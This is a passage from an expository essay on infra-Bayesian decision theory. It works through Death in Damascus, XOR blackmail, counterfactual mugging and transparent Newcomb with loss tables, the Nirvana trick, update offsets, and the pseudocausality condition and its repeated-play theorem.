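The full construction gives the same figures. With losses running from 0 for $1,000 to 1 for −$1, the coin policy has an expected loss of 0.5 if Death cannot see the coin. Suppose Death wrongly expects the agent always to flee. On tails the agent does flee and dies, which contributes 0.5. On heads it stays, which contradicts the prediction and contributes nothing, so the total is again 0.5. The other wrong predictions give lower losses, so the agent uses the coin. If Death sees the coin, the coin policy's expected loss rises to about 0.9995, compared with 0.9990 for always staying, so the agent stays.

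The causal agent with a reflective oracle could face only a Death who didn't foresee its coin flip. In the infra-Bayesian model, the modeller can change ν to describe either a Death who foresees the flip or one who doesn't, and the agent responds correctly to both.

This requires treating the toss as an observation. Suppose the model instead contained no coin and allowed a policy that stays with probability one half. If the state specifies that the agent will stay, half of the probability leads to its death in Damascus and the other half disappears. If the state specifies that it will flee, half leads to its death in Aleppo. The missing probability is in effect counted as escape, so the largest expected loss is 0.5, which corresponds to $499.50, even if Death foresees every toss and the agent always dies.

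The agent may not know whether Death can see its coin. If one hypothesis contains both possibilities, the coin policy has a worst case of −$0.50 and the agent stays. If each possibility is a separate hypothesis, and the agent gives probability k to the coin being hidden, the coin policy is worth 500k − 0.5 dollars and the agent uses the coin whenever k is above 0.1%. A modeller who can justify even a small probability that the coin is hidden therefore gets a different recommendation from one who leaves the question open.

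### Nirvana, the older version

The first version of the theory used infinite reward instead of missing probability. It represented a problem as a set of environments, each with a different policy written into it as the predictor's forecast. If the agent acted against the forecast, it went to a state of infinite reward, called Nirvana. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that two-boxes gets $1,000 if the predictor expected this and an infinite reward if the predictor didn't, so its worst case is $1,000. The worst case for one-boxing is $1,000,000, so the agent one-boxes.

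The model assumes that the agent is rewarded if it proves a perfect predictor wrong. A false prediction is therefore never the worst case, so the agent plans as if every prediction will be true. Kosoy justified this assumption to Filan by saying that the agent will never see this happen, so nothing it observes can conflict with the assumption.

Whether a false prediction should bring an infinite reward or an infinite punishment depends on the decision rule. An agent that judged policies by their best case would need the punishment, and it would then one-box as well. Under worst-case evaluation, the punishment would make every policy infinitely bad, so the agent would have no reason to prefer any of them.

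Kosoy described Nirvana as initially ad hoc. She and Appel later noticed that they could replace it with a transition to an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the infinite reward follows from the impossibility without the modeller having to add it. The zero contribution has the same role in the version that uses losses.

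These versions can differ when a prediction is wrong only some of the time. Any chance of an infinite reward makes the expected reward infinite. A random policy sometimes contradicts every definite forecast, so its expected reward would be infinite whatever the forecast, and the agent would choose at random in Newcomb's problem. A zero contribution removes the loss only from the part of the probability where the contradiction occurs. Both versions recommend the same policy when policies are deterministic and the agent acts once with no earlier observation, because each forecast is then either certainly right or certainly wrong.

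### Does the model only return what the modeller put in?

The Nirvana trick adds cases with false predictions to the model, gives them infinite value and relies on the decision rule to ignore them. A modeller who wants the agent to ignore these cases could simply leave them out. A critic can therefore object that the trick makes a choice the modeller has already made look like a result of the theory.

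Replacing Nirvana with a contradiction answers part of this objection. Filan said that the infinite reward seemed like a hack and that the empty transition was a more natural way to express impossibility, and Kosoy agreed. But the modeller still decides which transitions are impossible. A causal decision theorist counts two-boxing with a full box as a real possibility, so a modeller who returns the zero contribution for that case assumes she is wrong.

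Kosoy's other reply is that the theory is meant for an agent that meets the same problem repeatedly and has to find a model of it, whereas decision theorists usually start from a finished description of the problem, such as a causal diagram. The supra-POMDP is one hypothesis among many in the agent's prior, and nothing the agent observes in Newcomb's problem will refute it. If the agent learns well enough that its average loss approaches the lowest loss possible under that hypothesis, it must come to one-box. On this view, nobody needs to cross out the false predictions for the agent if its prior contains hypotheses of the right form.

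The reply is a good defence of the framework as a theory of learning, but the critic is right about the four problems worked through here. When the agent observes nothing before acting, the model ranks policies as ν does, and ν just lists what each policy earns. Conditioning on the act, with zero probability on a false prediction, gives the same recommendations wherever both acts have positive probability. Repeating Newcomb's problem doesn't distinguish the approaches either. If the predictor foresees even the agent's experiments, an ordinary learner that tries both acts gets $1,000,000 each time it one-boxes and $1,000 each time it two-boxes, so it can learn that one-boxing is better without any concept of contradiction.

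## Infra-Bayesian models when the agent observes something before acting

When an agent acts without observing anything first, its act always reveals whether the predictor was right. If the agent does observe something first, its policy has a separate entry for each possible observation, and it uses only one entry. If the predictor is wrong about an entry the agent doesn't use, no contradiction occurs and no probability disappears. The construction still has the same seven steps, but the correct prediction may no longer be the worst case.

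### The blackmail letter

In XOR blackmail, the agent's policy is either to pay or to refuse if it gets a letter. The loss is 0 if the agent loses no money, 0.001 if it loses $1,000 and 1 if it loses $1,000,000. The agent can contradict the prediction only if it gets a letter, which depends on the predicted policy and whether there are termites.

| Agent's policy | Predicted policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
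|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | letter, pays: 0.00099 | no letter: 0.01 | 0.01099 |
| pay | refuse | no letter: 0 | letter, contradiction: 0 | 0 |
| refuse | refuse | no letter: 0 | letter, refuses: 0.01 | 0.01 |
| refuse | pay | letter, contradiction: 0 | no letter: 0.01 | 0.01 |

The worst-case loss is 0.01099 if the agent pays and 0.01 if it refuses, so it refuses. These are the benchmark losses of $10,990 and $10,000, divided by a million.

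In the second row only 1% of the probability disappears, but that 1% contains the termites, so there is no loss left. In the fourth row 99% disappears and the expected loss is still 0.01, because all the damage is in the 1% that remains.

### Updating without forgetting the other branch

The table ranks the policies before any letter arrives, but the agent has to act afterwards. A Bayesian agent would discard the histories in which no letter came and rescale the rest. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, implement a different update. Each contribution θ comes with a number b, called the offset, which starts at zero. On observing an event E, the agent keeps the part of θ inside E and adds the expected loss of the part outside E to the offset:

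(θ, b) → (θ restricted to E, b + Σₓ∉E θ(x) · L(x))

Their version uses rewards instead of losses and rescales the whole set afterwards. The rescaling doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every policy, so the calculations below leave it out.

Suppose the letter has arrived. If the predictor expected payment, 0.99 of the probability remains, and the offset is 0.01, the expected loss from the case with termites and no letter. If he expected refusal, 0.01 of the probability remains and the offset is zero. Including the offsets, paying has an expected loss of 0.00099 + 0.01 = 0.01099 if he expected payment and 0 if he expected refusal. Refusing has an expected loss of 0.01 either way. The worst cases are therefore 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, the same as before the letter, so the agent still refuses. Without the offsets, they would be 0.00099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing,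 and the agent would pay.

### Paying after heads

In counterfactual mugging, a payoff of x dollars has a loss of (10,000 − x)/10,100, so the loss is 0 for receiving $10,000, about 0.9901 for receiving nothing, and 1 for paying $100.

| Agent's policy | Predicted policy | Heads (50%) | Tails (50%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | pay | pays $100: 0.5 | gets $10,000: 0 | 0.5 |
| pay | refuse | contradiction: 0 | gets nothing: 0.4950 | 0.4950 |
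| refuse | refuse | keeps $100: 0.4950 | gets nothing: 0.4950 | 0.9901 |
| refuse | pay | contradiction: 0 | gets $10,000: 0 | 0 |

Paying has a worst-case loss of 0.5, which corresponds to a gain of $4,950, while refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.9901, which corresponds to no gain. The agent's policy is therefore to pay.

Once the coin has landed heads, half the probability remains under either prediction. The offset is 0 if the predictor expected payment, because the agent would have received $10,000 on tails, and 0.4950 if he expected refusal. The worst-case loss is still 0.5 for paying and 0.9901 for refusing, so the agent pays. Without the offsets, the worst-case loss would be 0.5 for paying and 0.4950 for refusing, a difference equivalent to $50, so the agent would refuse.

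The agent pays even though it knows the coin landed heads and it won't receive the $10,000. Refusing is consistent only with a prediction of refusal, and under that prediction the agent would have received nothing on tails. The offset keeps this loss in the comparison between paying and refusing, even after the toss has ruled tails out.

Aryal and colleagues say the purpose of the offset is dynamic consistency, meaning that a plan that was best before the observation remains best after it. This explains how the agent keeps to its plan, but not why someone should pay if they think the tails branch stopped mattering when the coin landed.

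The agent also needs some definite information about the coin's bias. If the model left the bias completely open, the worst case for an agent that pays would be a coin that always lands heads. Paying would then have an expected loss of 1, compared with 0.9901 for refusing, so the agent would refuse.

### Is this evidential decision theory?

In Newcomb's problem, the infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential decision theorist who gives false predictions zero probability. A common objection is that the agent is just such a theorist. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a version with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when the accuracy was lower, which is the best policy in each case. They say that their agent, unlike an evidential decision theorist, one-boxes for the right reason.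 But this test can't distinguish the two theories. An evidential decision theorist, who conditions on the act, would also switch at 55%, and they had given their agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance.

David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT recommends managing the news, or choosing acts for the good news they would bring rather than for their results. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but deny that Newcomb's problem proves it, since two other theories, FDT and cohesive decision theory, give the same answer as EDT there. XOR blackmail is a better test, because paying brings the good news that there are no termites but doesn't remove any.

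The next table compares EDT with the infra-Bayesian rule and two altered versions of that rule. The first drops the offsets. The second keeps them but averages the two predictions with equal weight instead of taking the worse one.

| Rule | XOR blackmail | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | pay | refuse |
| Infra-Bayesian | refuse | pay |
| Infra-Bayesian without offsets | pay | refuse |
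| Infra-Bayesian with averaging | pay | refuse |

If the agent averages instead of taking the worst case, its expected losses in the blackmail problem are about 0.0055 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. A payer benefits from the possibility that the predictor expected a refusal, because paying then produces a contradiction and the loss from termites is not counted. Taking the worst case removes this benefit. In the mugging, averaging gives 0.4975 for paying and 0.4950 for refusing, because a refuser benefits from the possibility that the predictor expected payment. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore needs both the offsets and the worst case to match the benchmark, both of which an ordinary EDT agent lacks.

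Updateless EDT, which conditions on a policy instead of an act, is closer to the infra-Bayesian agent, since it also refuses the blackmailer and pays the mugger. They differ in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where updateless EDT does better.

### A full box that never appears

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. Suppose a perfect predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The loss is 0 for getting $1,000,000, 0.999 for getting $1,000 and 1 for getting nothing.

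| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Loss in the problem | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-box | two-box | 0 | 0.999 |
| one-box | one-box | 0 | 1 |
| two-box | two-box | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| two-box | one-box | 1 | 1 |

The first two policies earn the million, because the agent always finds a full box and takes only that one. But in the model, the first ties with always two-boxing and the second does worse.

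For example, suppose an agent would one-box if it saw a full box and two-box if it saw an empty one, but the predictor wrongly expects it to two-box either way. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent sees this and takes both boxes, as predicted. The predictor is wrong only about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which never happens. No contradiction occurs, so the full loss of 0.999 counts.

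The agent therefore plans for an empty box, whatever its policy. Intervening on the policy avoids this mistake because it also changes the prediction to match the policy. Updateless EDT avoids it too, since having a policy of one-boxing when the box is full is conclusive evidence that the box contains the million.

Schwarz would not object to two-boxing here, because he thinks taking both transparent boxes is the rational choice. His reason is that it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though nearly everyone who takes one leaves with a million. But the model doesn't support this argument. Its agent is indifferent about what to do when it sees a full box because it plans as if it will never see one.

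A different version reverses the result. Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if he expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty. The best policy is to one-box if the box is empty and two-box if it is full. The predictor then fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes for $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian agent finds this policy. If the predictor wrongly expected it to two-box on seeing an empty box, he would show it an empty box, and it would contradict his prediction by one-boxing. The choice is hard even to formulate in EDT, because the agent would have to condition on seeing an empty box, which has probability zero if it follows the best policy.

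### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates these cases is pseudocausality. Let ν again be the rule that defines the problem. For a policy π, let supp(ν_π) be the set of histories that have a positive probability under π. Let C_π* be the set of histories in which every act is one that π* would have chosen, whatever the observations. The problem is pseudocausal if it has a best policy π* such that, for every policy π,

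if supp(ν_π) ⊆ C_π*, then π is also a best policy.

An agent with a worse policy must have some chance of doing something that π* would not do. Otherwise, its actions will never reveal that it has the worse policy.

To check this, one finds the best policies, lists what could happen under each of the others, and looks for a worse policy that never departs from the best one.

In XOR blackmail, the best policy is to refuse. An agent whose policy is to pay gets a letter 99% of the time and pays, which an agent with the best policy would never do, so the problem is pseudocausal. Counterfactual mugging is also pseudocausal, because the best policy is to pay and an agent that refuses departs from it whenever the coin lands heads.

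With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, one best policy is to one-box when the box is full and two-box when it is empty. An agent that always two-boxes never sees a full box, so it acts as this policy would on everything it sees, but it gets only $1,000. The other best policy is to always one-box. An agent that two-boxes only when the box is full always sees an empty box and one-boxes, as that policy would, but gets nothing. Neither best policy meets the condition, so the problem is not pseudocausal.

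A theorem connects the condition with repeated play. Suppose the agent faces the same problem in round after round, and round k has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The closer γ is to 1, the more the later rounds matter. If the problem is pseudocausal, then

lim (γ → 1) | min_π (loss in the model) − min_π (loss in the problem) | = 0

As γ approaches 1, policies whose loss approaches the minimum in the model also have loss approaching the minimum in the original decision problem. The proof has four main steps.

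1. The model always allows the correct prediction, so a policy's worst case in the model is at least as bad as its loss in the problem.
2. Suppose the agent follows π* in every round. By pseudocausality, any prediction that would raise its loss above the minimum has some chance of leading to a contradiction.
3. There are finitely many predictions to consider, so each harmful one leaves at most some fixed fraction r of the probability, where r is less than 1. After m rounds with harmful predictions, at most rᵐ of the probability remains.
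4. If m is small, the harmful rounds have little weight in the total. If m is large, they have almost no probability. Either way, the loss approaches the minimum.

In 2025 Kosoy restated this result in a more general setting, under the name disambiguative decision theory. There, the infra-Bayesian rule and FDT agree on the repeated problem once the number of rounds is large enough. Kosoy now calls the condition defined above "stability" and uses "pseudocausality" for a stricter condition. Regardless of payoffs, the stricter condition doesn't allow what happens to depend at all on what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero. The empty-box version satisfies stability but not pseudocausality, because the predictor responds to what the agent would do with an empty box that the agent never sees.

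### A predictor who sometimes fills the box by mistake

Transparent Newcomb becomes pseudocausal if the predictor still fills the box with a small probability ε when he expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. An agent that always two-boxes then sometimes sees a full box and takes both boxes, which departs from the best policy.

The best possible payoff is now $1,001,000, so the losses are about 0.001 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 0 for $1,001,000. Write α for the first of these and β for the second. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to two-box whatever it sees, in each of n rounds. The expected loss per round is

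- always two-boxing: β(1 − ε)
- one-boxing on a full box and two-boxing on an empty one: β(1 − ε)ⁿ

The two policies tie in a single round, but the second improves over more rounds because a full box eventually appears and the agent contradicts the prediction by taking only that box. The factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that n rounds pass without a full box.

For many rounds, predicting wrongly every time is no longer the worst case for the one-boxer. If the predictor is wrong about it in only m of the n rounds, its expected loss is

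(1 − ε)ᵐ · [α + (m/n)(β − α)]

With ε at 1%, the one-boxer's worst-case loss is about 0.979 over two rounds, 0.366 over a hundred and 0.037 over a thousand. The worst-case loss from always two-boxing stays at 0.989. As n grows, the one-boxer's worst-case loss approaches α, its loss when the prediction is correct.

The smaller the error probability ε, the more rounds are needed. If ε is one in a million, a thousand rounds make almost no difference. The direction of the error also matters. Suppose the predictor sometimes leaves the box empty for agents that would one-box on seeing it full, but never fills it for agents that would two-box. An agent that always two-boxes then still never sees a full box, so the problem remains non-pseudocausal by the definition above, however often the predictor errs in this way.

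### One round or many

The theorem applies only in the limit of many rounds. In XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging, the model agrees with the benchmark in a single round, but this follows from the tables, not from pseudocausality. Kosoy discusses a coordination problem that is pseudocausal and can still go wrong in one round.

The predictor tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A, B or C. C always pays $3. A or B pays $4 if the predictor expects the agent to press the same button when the coin lands the other way, and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to press the same button, either A or B, whichever way the coin lands, which pays $4. With losses of 0 for $4, 0.25 for $3 and 1 for nothing, the model gives the following results in one round.

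- If the agent always presses A, the worst prediction is that it presses A on heads and B on tails. On heads it gets nothing, which contributes 0.5. On tails it contradicts the prediction. The expected loss is 0.5.
- If it always presses C, the worst prediction is the correct one, and the expected loss is 0.25.

The agent therefore takes the $3. Over n rounds, each wrong prediction about the first policy removes half the remaining probability, so that policy's worst-case loss falls to 1/(2n). The loss from pressing C stays at 0.25, so the agent prefers A from three rounds on.

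Adding a constant to every loss can change this result. Adding 1, for example, doesn't change which policy has the lowest average loss in the problem. But in the model, always pressing A then has a worst case of 1 and always pressing C has a worst case of 1.25, so the agent presses A even in a single round. This happens because a contradiction always counts as zero loss, so raising the other losses makes false predictions less harmful by comparison. Kosoy acknowledges that this dependence is odd and that CDT, EDT and FDT don't share it.

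If the added constant grows without limit, any chance of a contradiction eventually rules out a prediction. This rule picks a best policy in one round of any problem that meets the theorem's condition, including transparent Newcomb with an occasional full box. However, it treats an error of one in a trillion completely differently from no error, and an agent could never learn from experience which of the two it faced. Kosoy thinks this makes the rule incompatible with learning. A modeller can use this rule to get the right answer in a single round, or use the learnable rule and rely on repetition.

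The predicted policy is completely open again at the start of each round, so the agent doesn't gradually learn what the predictor thinks. Missing probability does accumulate across rounds. A contradiction in round 50 removes the entire history, including the losses from the first 49 rounds. This makes sense if the predictor is never wrong about the agent's policy, because such a history then couldn't have happened. If the predictor could be wrong, those losses would be real, and the modeller would have to include the predictor's errors in ν.

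An agent that has to discover the problem for itself also needs to include this model, or one close to it, among its hypotheses. It can learn from experience only if those hypotheses connect one round with the next. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent two gambles whose chances of paying out could change every round, from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. The agent always took the second, and would have done so however often the first paid out. In another of their experiments, the agent left open whether the better of two gambles carried a rare catastrophe. In worlds where there was a 99% chance that it did not, the agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

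The theorem also covers more than any working program does. The implementation by Aryal and colleagues handles only problems whose state doesn't change, and they leave decisions with several steps to future work. An agent that receives a letter and then responds already needs more than one step.

### Should the agent be expected to succeed?

Kosoy argues that failing in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor may not be a defect, because a learning agent should abandon a hypothesis when it observes something impossible under it. An agent that always two-boxes and understands the problem is certain that it will never see a full box. If it saw one, it would have reason to think it faced a different problem, so it would have no reason to follow a plan made for this one. Kosoy therefore proposes pseudocausality as one condition for a decision problem to be fair.

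This explains well why a learner might get stuck with an empty box, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the result. An agent that one-boxes on a full box sees one every time and earns a million, so it never has to act on an impossible observation. The full box is impossible only under the worse policy. One critic of the approach expects learning agents to overcome this difficulty, and takes the failure as evidence that the model only returns what the modeller put into it. Kosoy suspects that no learner can succeed, but has not proved this.

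The critic's diagnosis fits transparent Newcomb better than the other two problems. In transparent Newcomb, the modeller has specified in ν the right payoff for every policy, but the model still fails to rank the policies correctly, so it does not even preserve all the information it was given. In XOR blackmail and the mugging, the model reproduces the ranking in ν, but only by combining the worst case with a particular way of updating.

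A related theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, may handle Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes better. Kosoy expects its agents to one-box when they face the problem repeatedly, but describes another case where they might fail. An agent presses one of two buttons and then faces Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would one-box after pressing either button. An agent that intends to press the first button may regard pressing the second as something it would never do, and so not treat what follows as its own choice. It then has no settled policy for that case, and may take both boxes.
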